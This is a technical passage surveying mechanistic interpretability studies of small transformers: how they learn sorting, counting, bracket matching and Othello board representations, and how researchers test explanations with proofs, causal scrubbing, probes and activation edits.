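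Solution type doesn't always predict how well a model handles longer lists. When each layer had two heads, models of both types handled them. Some models that became two-stage because of the larger second-layer scale did somewhat worse on long lists than the rest. So neither a perfect score at the training length nor the setup shows which algorithm a model learned from a given seed. Researchers should remove the second attention layer from the exact model they plan to use, and test that model on consecutive integers and longer lists.

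### Finding the minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer architecture to find only the smallest number in a list, which is the first step in sorting. Each list had 16 integers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. They again got both single-stage and two-stage models, but unlike in sorting, the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

The two types fail on different inputs. Two-stage models do worse when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models do better on those lists but worse on lists with repeated numbers. Repeats are difficult because the attention on all the copies adds up. The minimum gets more attention than $n$ copies of the second-smallest number only if its score is higher by more than $\ln n$, which is about 2.3 for ten copies. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps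 create this margin, but they didn't analyze the minimum-finding models in as much detail as the sorting models.

On a third task, making change by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with more coins. The models varied continuously instead of falling into two clear groups. The number of layers a model uses therefore doesn't predict how it behaves on longer inputs unless the researcher also knows which inputs each solution gets wrong.

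### Two ways to count

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) studied the histogram task in *Counting in Small Transformers*. In this task, the model replaces each letter with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. They identified two strategies and wrote down weights that implement each.

Relation-based counting compares letters in the attention layer. In one version, the sequence starts with a BOS token whose embedding is the sum of all the letter embeddings. Each position attends with weight 1 to BOS and to every copy of its own letter, including itself, and with weight 0 to all other letters. The weights don't have to sum to one because there is no softmax. Each copy then adds 1 to the component of that position's vector along the BOS direction, and a single MLP neuron can read the count from this component.

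In inventory-based counting, the attention layer averages the whole sequence without comparing letters. The average contains each letter in proportion to its frequency, here 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. The residual stream adds one full copy of the current letter. The MLP has a neuron for each letter, which measures that letter's component, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. At a B, the neuron for B gets 1 + 3/6 and outputs 3/6, while the neurons for A and D get less than 1 and output zero. Multiplying 3/6 by the sequence length gives the count, 3.

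With an alphabet of 32 letters, the two strategies produce these values for the example:

| Current letter | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Relation-based: component along the BOS direction | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Inventory-based: output of the letter's own neuron | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

Relation-based and inventory-based counting both use perpendicular embeddings, so the embedding size $d$ must be at least the alphabet size $T$. The number $p$ of MLP neurons can be as low as 1 for relation-based counting but must be at least $T$ for inventory-based counting.

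The type of attention determines which strategies a model can use. If the model has softmax attention but no BOS token, the attention weights on the letters sum to one at each position. Any direction shared by all the letters then receives the same total weight whatever the count is, so it can't encode the count, and the model has to use the inventory strategy.

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer models of many sizes on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32. The results largely matched these predictions. Models with a BOS token reached or came close to 100% accuracy once $d$ exceeded 32, even with very small MLPs. Models with softmax and no BOS token came close to 100% only when both $d$ and $p$ were at least about 32.

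They also examined a model with a BOS token and only two MLP neurons, feeding its MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings. The predicted count depended on the share of BOS in the mixture and hardly at all on which letters were present, as expected from relation-based counting. The attention weights matched the construction less closely. The model attended less to copies of the current letter than to other letters, although the weight on BOS still varied with the count. In a model without a BOS token, the prediction depended mainly on the share of the current letter, as expected from inventory-based counting.

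A model's size can therefore rule out a strategy, but it can't show which one the model uses when both are possible. A model with a BOS token and at least 32 MLP neurons could use either strategy or a mixture. Behrens and colleagues looked for signs of each in the MLP weights of such models and could not tell which was in use. Researchers who want a counting model with known ground truth should choose a model size and attention type that allow only one strategy, or test the trained model directly.

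### Limits on counting

Some models counted almost perfectly even though their embeddings had fewer dimensions than the alphabet had letters. The directions representing the letters overlap, which adds noise, but the answer is a whole number, so small errors disappear when the model picks the nearest count. Softmax also helps by reducing the attention on letters that only partly match. Longer sequences leave less room for error because there are more possible counts to distinguish.

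In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) calculated how large an embedding inventory-based counting needs when a model counts how often the last token occurs in a sequence of $n$ tokens. The method works for any length if the embedding size is at least the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding size, some sequences produce an error that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

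In their other solution, the last token attends only to copies of itself. With $c$ copies, each gets a weight of $1/c$, which the MLP has to turn back into a count, as in `sort_unique`. The embedding size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to $n$. Behrens and colleagues' construction can still use a single neuron because their models choose from a list of possible counts, so the output layer, rather than the MLP, grows with the sequence length.

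Softmax attention averages over tokens, so a model with neither positional encodings nor a special token such as BOS can't distinguish "A B" from "A B A B". It can learn what fraction of the tokens are A, but not how many A's there are.

Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers with embedding sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. With larger embeddings, more layers or more heads, this still happened, but at a larger vocabulary size. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones. A counting testbed therefore needs a limited vocabulary and range of lengths, since outside those limits the model may have no accurate counting algorithm to recover.

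### Using proofs to test an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested explanations of group networks by the minimum accuracy each could guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same kind of test to transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

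The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the residual stream's path around the head hardly matter.

Gross and colleagues wrote programs of different lengths that each compute a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and proved that the bounds hold for any weights. The simplest program runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs and needs no explanation of how the model works. Shorter programs use such an explanation to group inputs, and assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible.

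For example, one program checks only lists with at most three different numbers. To cover the list 12, 3, 40, 7, it checks lists that contain 40, end in 7, and fill the other places with copies of numbers from the original list. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right on all these simpler lists, it must be right on the original too. Still shorter programs also use the fact that much smaller numbers receive little attention, or replace the matrix of attention scores with its largest component, which depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

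| What the program does | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also groups together the numbers that get little attention | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplifies the attention scores | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| Simplifies the attention scores with a cheaper limit on the error | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ |
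| Does the same and also simplifies the route that bypasses the head | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

All of these guarantees are correct, including the last, which puts the model's accuracy at 28.3% or higher. The model in fact gets nearly all inputs right. A loose bound means that the proof discarded information that mattered for the guarantee, not that the model performs badly.

Sometimes the problem is the explanation itself. When programs replaced the attention scores with a single component, their bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that component was more dominant, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee. The researchers also had trouble shortening the part of the proof about copying. They link such difficulties to gaps in their understanding of the model, in this case of how the weights copy 64 different numbers using a residual stream of only 32 dimensions.

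But a bound can also be loose when the explanation is good. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which has a small error term that looks like noise. These errors mostly don't add up in the actual model, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it can rule it out. When Gross and colleagues bounded the errors in each matrix separately, the total error allowed for was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound could be due to either a poor explanation or a proof that overestimates the error.

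This method works well for checking models trained from many different seeds. Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation on one model and then ran the same programs on all 151. The 70.2% bound had a standard deviation of only 3.3 percentage points across seeds, which suggests that the models had learned similar algorithms. A model with a very different algorithm should get a much lower bound, and researchers could then examine it separately.

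The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, doubts that such guarantees can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimating the accuracy instead, by treating the unexplained errors as unrelated unless someone finds a pattern in them. For the same model, these estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But unlike a proven bound, an estimate can be too high if the errors have a pattern that nobody has noticed.

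ARC also proposes scoring an explanation by adding its length in bits to the number of bits needed to account for whatever it leaves unexplained, so a partial explanation can get credit even when it proves nothing. For example, if a logic circuit with eight inputs always outputs "true", its 256 outputs take 256 bits to account for without an explanation. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" reduces the total to about 107 bits. A full explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits.

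Even a very small network with a simple task can be too hard to explain this well. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. One recurrent network finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. It has 432 parameters, while the models that find the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 each. According to *AlgZoo*, estimating this recurrent network's performance from its mechanism as efficiently as by running it on random inputs would be "a major research breakthrough".

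## Checking explanations of models that match brackets

Gross and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs, which is difficult for all but the smallest networks. An easier test is to swap activations in every way that should not change the model's answers if the explanation is right, then check whether the answers change. Researchers developed this test partly on a transformer that checks whether brackets match. Other work on bracket models has shown that attention patterns can easily mislead when examined on their own.

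### Counting and stacks

With one type of bracket, a correct checker only needs to count. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A string is balanced if its final depth is zero and its depth never goes below zero.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Final depth | Lowest depth | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
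| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | −1 | No |

The second string has two opening and two closing brackets, so a model that compared only the totals would accept it. The depth shows the mistake at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match.

Counting fails with several types of bracket. In `([)]`, the round and square brackets each pass both conditions, but the pairs cross. A correct checker has to track the order of the open brackets, usually with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it checks that the bracket on top matches, then removes it. In this example, `[` is on top when the checker reaches `)`, so the string is unbalanced.

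The balanced strings with $k$ types of bracket form the Dyck language $\text{Dyck}_k$, and $\text{Dyck}_{k,D}$ contains those nested at most $D$ deep. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, explain that researchers study these languages because, by a theorem from 1959, any context-free language can be derived from a Dyck language and a simpler, regular one. Context-free languages cover much of the nested syntax of programming languages.

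Transformers have no built-in stack, but they can check whether brackets match in several ways. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes one that marks adjacent matching brackets, then repeats this in later layers, ignoring brackets that are already marked. On `(()())`, the first round marks the two inner pairs and the second marks the outer one. Weiss and colleagues also wrote a RASP program that compiles to a bracket checker, though *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls it unclear whether trained transformers learn anything similar.

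### Turning an explanation into swaps

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested an explanation of a trained bracket classifier in *Causal scrubbing* (2022). The model has three layers with two heads each, and classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings, 26% of which are balanced.

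The model gives its answer at a start token before the first bracket, which is probably why it learned to count from right to left. According to the explanation, a head in the first layer attends about equally to the current bracket and all later ones, so its output encodes the share of these brackets that are opening brackets. In a balanced string, this share is exactly 1/2 at the first bracket and never more than 1/2 at any other. For `(()())`, the shares are 1/2, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 0 and 0. For `())(`, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the string is unbalanced because the share at the last bracket is more than 1/2.

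The first two MLP layers turn these shares into test results. Two later heads, which we can call the count heads, then pass on whether the totals are equal. A third, the depth head, passes on whether any position failed.

Causal scrubbing turns this explanation into a list of permitted activation swaps. Suppose the model is classifying `(()())`. If the count heads carry only the result of the count test, their outputs can come from any other string that passes it, such as `())(`. The depth head's output can come from any string that passes the depth test from the right, such as `()))`. Activations that the explanation leaves out can come from a random string. All of the swapped activations may therefore come from unbalanced strings, but if the explanation is right, the model should still output "balanced".

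A more detailed explanation also specifies where each head gets its information. To test it, the algorithm works backward from the output and makes the same kind of swap at each earlier step. It makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacement strings at random.

The score compares the resulting loss with two baselines. The unmodified model's loss of 0.0003 counts as 100%, and the loss of 4.30 after shuffling its outputs among the strings counts as 0%.

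| Explanation | Loss | Performance preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count heads compare the totals, and the depth head checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The second version, plus a separate depth test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
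| The same, with a corrected formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### What the failures exposed

The first version of the explanation missed that the count heads reject strings that start with a closing bracket. Correcting this raised the score from 88% to 93%. The researchers could not have identified the error from the score alone. They found it by plotting the heads' effects on the output for different groups of strings.

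The depth head caused more problems. The first-layer head also attends somewhat to earlier brackets, so the simple shares were slightly wrong. Some positions that passed the depth test also carried signs of imbalance. With up to 40 positions drawn from different strings, a single false sign of imbalance could make the model answer "unbalanced". In the 77% version, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

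A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so its score should normally fall. But when the researchers added a claim to the 77% version about which parts of the depth head's input matter, the score rose to 84% without the corrected formula. They concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because drawing the parts from different strings had diluted the false alarms.

The final score of 72% is also hard to interpret. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. The scrubbed model is still more accurate (82%) than a model that always answers "unbalanced" (74%), but its loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong. In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, a co-author wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." According to the same discussion,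 these negative results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

Wrong explanations can also score well. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) applied the method to small computations with known answers. One computed whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers, and the explanation that it computed $x_0 > x_1$ got a perfect score. The two comparisons always agree, so the test can't distinguish them unless the explanation describes the intermediate steps. The paper also found false explanations that passed because the swaps improved some answers and worsened others, leaving the average loss unchanged. An unchanged average is therefore weaker evidence than answers that stay the same on every input.

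### The balance condition

Many studies look for an algorithm in attention patterns instead of testing the whole model. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found that learned attention maps were compatible with a stack. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) then constructed a two-layer transformer that works this way. Its first layer computes the depth, and its second attends to the nearest opening bracket at the matching depth.

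Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked which attention patterns are possible in a two-layer model that predicts the next bracket. They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The key requirement in this setting is that a matched pair has no effect on later predictions.

The proof works by inserting matched pairs, much like the pumping lemma, a standard argument about regular languages. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has an open bracket to close. Inserting `()` earlier in the string doesn't change which closing bracket is correct. But if the pair's contributions to the attention output don't cancel, each copy adds the same vector $u$. After $\beta$ copies, layer normalization turns the output into

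$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the contribution of the rest of the string and contains the type of the open bracket. As an invented example, let $v$ be (1, 0) for a round bracket and (−1, 0) for a square one, and let $u$ be (0, 0.1).

| Inserted pairs | Output if a round bracket is open | Output if a square bracket is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 10 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
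| 1,000 | (0.01, 1.00) | (−0.01, 1.00) |

With enough pairs, the outputs become almost identical and the final MLP can't tell which bracket to close. A model that is correct at every length must therefore have $u = 0$. Let $o$ and $c$ be the vectors of a matching opening and closing bracket, and let $q$ be the vector of a later closing bracket that attends to them. Leaving aside the part that normalization removes, the pair cancels when

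$$e^{qW_{QK}o^\top}\, oW_{OV} + e^{qW_{QK}c^\top}\, cW_{OV} = 0$$

The two written vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. Those lengths don't depend on $q$, so the ratio can't either. This gives the balance condition, for any two attending brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$:

$$(q_1 - q_2)\, W_{QK}\, (o - c)^\top = 0$$

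Nothing in this formula requires a head to attend to the bracket it needs to match. A head with uniform attention gives every token the same score, so both sides are zero for any string. Suppose each opening bracket writes a direction for its type and depth, and its partner writes the negative of that direction. In the string `[()([]`, $s$ stands for square and $r$ for round, and the number is the depth:

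| Bracket | `[` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written direction | $+s_1$ | $+r_2$ | $-r_2$ | $+r_2$ | $+s_3$ | $-s_3$ |

The sum is $s_1 + r_2$, which lists the brackets still open. The current depth is 2, so the MLP reads the direction for depth 2 and predicts `)`. The first layer can also use uniform attention, because comparing the surplus of opening brackets with the start token gives the depth. As in inventory-based counting, attention only computes a sum, and the MLP uses it to make the prediction. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these exceeded 99% accuracy.

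The exact condition applies to a model that is correct at every length. A nearly perfect model trained on strings of length $N$ must satisfy an approximate version, in which a pair's leftover effect, relative to the useful signal, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The proofs assume that normalization comes before the attention output joins the residual stream. If normalization comes afterward, as in the GPT-style arrangement the paper discusses, a similar condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees that a perfect model exists for every length.

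### Attention patterns in trained models

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most didn't have the stack-like attention pattern. The patterns differed between random seeds. Over 40 seeds, the average squared distance between two models' attention matrices was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. If every model had learned the stack-like pattern, these distances would have been close to zero.

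The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. To encourage balance, the researchers placed a nested block such as `(())` before a training string and penalized any change in the model's predictions for the rest. The penalty reduced violations of the balance condition and improved accuracy on long strings. Among models trained normally on complete strings, those with larger violations also generalized worse to long strings. That correlation disappeared for models trained on unfinished strings, although the penalty still helped. The size of the violation therefore does not reliably predict how well a given model will handle long strings.

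Patterns that look meaningful can also be irrelevant. In a four-layer model trained to copy its input, one layer seemed to attend to closing brackets and others to particular bracket types. These patterns did not explain the copying, which the residual stream can do without attention.

More recent models have learned the pattern that was missing here. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer, one-head models on sequences with 20 to 40 bracket types and nesting depths of 10 to 18. In their main models, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the bracket to be matched. On the harder tasks, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

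The number of bracket types may explain the difference. The uniform-attention solution needs one direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. In the main experiments of Wen and colleagues, it needs 8 directions, which fit easily into 50 dimensions. With 20 types and a depth of 10, it needs 200 directions, while Sharma and colleagues used at most 64 dimensions. Neither study tested this explanation, and training on longer strings may also have mattered.

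Sharma and colleagues also found that a linear probe could partly recover the depth from the residual stream, but removing the probe's direction there did not change accuracy on the harder tasks. When they instead removed directions found by probes from the vectors that the head compares, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more. They conclude that the attention layer probably uses such information to find the bracket. A model trained with one additional seed reached similar accuracy, but its first layer did the matching.

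Unbalanced attention doesn't always cause errors at ordinary lengths. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered a short program from a one-layer model for brackets nested at most two deep. The program reproduced the model's perfect accuracy even though the attention was unbalanced. According to the paper, the imbalance may still cause errors on unboundedly long inputs.

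Larger models can combine several mechanisms. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many heads and neurons make separate predictions about which brackets to close. Some of these components are reliable, but the model makes mistakes when the ones that promote wrong answers dominate. Studying one reliable head would therefore not explain the model's errors.

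### Why one weight matrix is not enough

Wen and colleagues also argued against interpreting a model from a single weight matrix. They proved that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be pruned, by setting chosen weights to zero, so that it behaves almost exactly like any given smaller transformer. Pairs of random layers can imitate the smaller model's layers, and the remaining layers can be pruned to pass their input along unchanged.

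Those remaining layers can be anywhere in the network, so someone who inspects one matrix could be looking at a layer that only passes information along. The same large network can be pruned to imitate two different transformers, with that matrix identical in both pruned versions, so the matrix can't show which algorithm the network uses.

This result proves that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. It also doesn't rule out learning something from one matrix when the rest of the model is known, as with the attention scores of the sorting models. Wen and colleagues limit their criticism to "myopic" methods, which examine parts in isolation. They say their criticism doesn't contradict circuit-level analysis of a particular model, such as Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition.

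### A procedure for testing an explanation

1. **Inspect whole routes.** Look at what each bracket writes as well as how much attention it gets, and at what the MLP does with the sum. Do this in every layer of the saved model. Then write down which variable each part is supposed to carry.
2. **Prepare strings that separate the variables.** For a counting model, include strings such as `())(`, which fail only the depth test, and others that fail only the count test. For several types, include crossed pairs such as `([)]`. Each variable needs many strings with the same value, since otherwise there is nothing to swap in.
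3. **Make swaps that should change nothing.** Exchange activations between strings that agree on the variable, and insert matched pairs before an open bracket that the model still has to close. Record the change in each answer, because averages can hide errors that cancel. In the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a commenter suggests judging an explanation by the worst set of swaps it permits.
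4. **Make swaps that should change the answer.** Change one variable and keep the others fixed. To test whether a part carries the bracket's type, use the same string with that bracket's type changed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) scored how well estimates of each bracket's importance agreed with the Dyck rules. The score was 1.000 when the replacement was the other bracket type and 0.684 when it was zero.
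5. **Add controls.** Block random connections as well as the one that the explanation names, and compare the final loss with that of a constant guess. Report balanced and unbalanced strings separately.

Researchers should drop an explanation, or the part of it that failed, if swapping activations that should be interchangeable repeatedly changes the model's answer, or if changing a supposedly essential variable has no effect. For instance, if blocking attention to the matching bracket leaves accuracy unchanged, the model doesn't need that connection, however clear the attention pattern looks. Before rejecting an explanation, researchers should check that the intervention hasn't put the model in a state that no real string produces.

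## Finding the board in models trained on game moves

A model that predicts moves in a board game can use the contents of every square, a much larger variable than the number or short stack that a model needs to track to check brackets. The rules of the game determine the correct board after each move, but they don't determine how the model computes it, and researchers have only partly worked that out.

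### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs flip to that color. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

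In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and about 25 million parameters. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The model never receives the board, the rules or the colors of the discs. It learned only by predicting the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.

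The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another model on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second model's error rate was 0.02%.

### Why the labels decided the result

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the residual stream. Linear probes did poorly and probes with a hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same model by changing the labels. Their probe classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" instead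 of black or white.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The black/white labels and the mine/yours labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between them, but a linear probe can't. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

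| About to move | Disc | $m$ | $t$ | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

The disc is black when the product $mt$ is 1. Suppose the residual stream contains $m$ and $t$ in separate directions, but not their product. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores of the two black cases add up to $2\gamma$, and so do those of the two white cases. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why it succeeded.

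The relative labels suit the task because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, so the same calculation works for both colors. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their own Othello model are of this kind. The first analysis identified the right variable but described it in the wrong coordinates, as with multiplication and the discrete logarithm.

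### What a probe could score without tracking flips

Even the failed linear probe classified about three-quarters of the squares correctly. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, since a square is empty unless it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four in the center. The color of a disc is also partly predictable from who placed it.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such information predicts the board by training classifiers on summaries of the moves, computed without simulating flips. Garg called the classifiers' accuracy the floor. For example, if a row contains a black disc followed by two white ones and black plays on the far side, the two white discs flip, but the summary still lists them as white's.

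The simplest summary, with just the square's location and the move number, gave an accuracy of 0.62. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves and how far it was from the latest one raised this to 0.66. The fullest summary also recorded who had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, and reached 0.80. Always guessing the most common state would score 0.46. To compare a probe with the floor, Garg calculated what share of the remaining gap it closes:

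$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a classifier that ignores flips, so its score is not evidence that the model tracks flips. The mine/yours result is well supported.

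The nonlinear probe's 45% probably understates what the model represents. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The same formula gives about 90% for the original accuracy of 98.3%, although that probe was scored on different positions. The floor also depends on the summary used. A summary that included guesses at flips based on simple rules would raise the floor and leave less to attribute to the model.

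Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square of a chessboard into 13 states, one for an empty square and one for each type of piece in each color. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that, as with Othello, linear probes succeeded on chess only with mine/yours labels.

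Their chess model reads a game one character at a time, so the correct board is undefined partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3". They therefore measured the board only at the periods in the transcript. They also ignored pieces still on their starting squares, because the stage of the game already helps predict those. Leaving out these pieces and the blank squares lowered the linear probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.99 to 0.98.

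### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses the board that the probes decode, Li and colleagues changed one disc's color in the activations and checked whether the model then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. They ran the model on an unfinished game and used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the last move until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as the new color. They repeated this in every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers could still use unedited information. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original color.

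Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in every layer.

Both teams scored the edits the same way. For a changed board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the legal moves missing from them plus the illegal moves among them. Without an edit, the predictions still match the old board and contain two or three errors.

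| Change | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in legal play | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable in legal play | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |
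| Undo a flip from the latest move | Subtracting a "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The unreachable boards are the strictest test, since the model can't have learned the right moves for them from any game in training. The last row uses a different variable, which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also represents this, and that removing the information partly restores the previous board.

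Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's internal board one layer at a time and had the most success in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although probes were about as accurate there as in other layers. The model has probably already used the board by then. The same may be true of their smallest model, which has one layer and one head. It plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes can recover the board from it, but editing the board didn't change its moves. Only the output matrix follows that layer, so the failed edit can't show whether the layer used the board internally.

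In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that a probe used in the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they took as evidence that the representation is unique. The test rules out only a second linear copy. The 33% is also oddly low unless the score weights the three possible states of a square equally, because a probe that always answered "empty" should get nearly half the squares right.

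### A readable board that resists editing

Whether edits succeed may depend on the rules of Othello. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same architecture on three simpler versions of the game. In the first, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own color, and trapped discs still flip. The second has the same placement rule but no flips. The third keeps Othello's usual placement rule but has no flips, so every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern in a different order.

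Probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective. This is unsurprising in the checkerboard version, where a probe can learn each square's color once and then only has to detect whether the square is occupied. The version with adjacent placement and flips is more informative, because predicting its legal moves still requires tracking the whole board. Moves in that version flip 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello, and edits along the probe's directions already worked much less well.

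Brodjian and colleagues suggest that training leads a model to compress its history into a board only when this helps prediction enough. They also warn that a failed edit shows only that the probe's directions don't control the model. In a second environment, with moving discs seen through a row of sensors, such edits failed for the discs' continuous positions. But a separate network that computed a whole new activation from the desired positions could still control the predictions.

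### How the model computes the board

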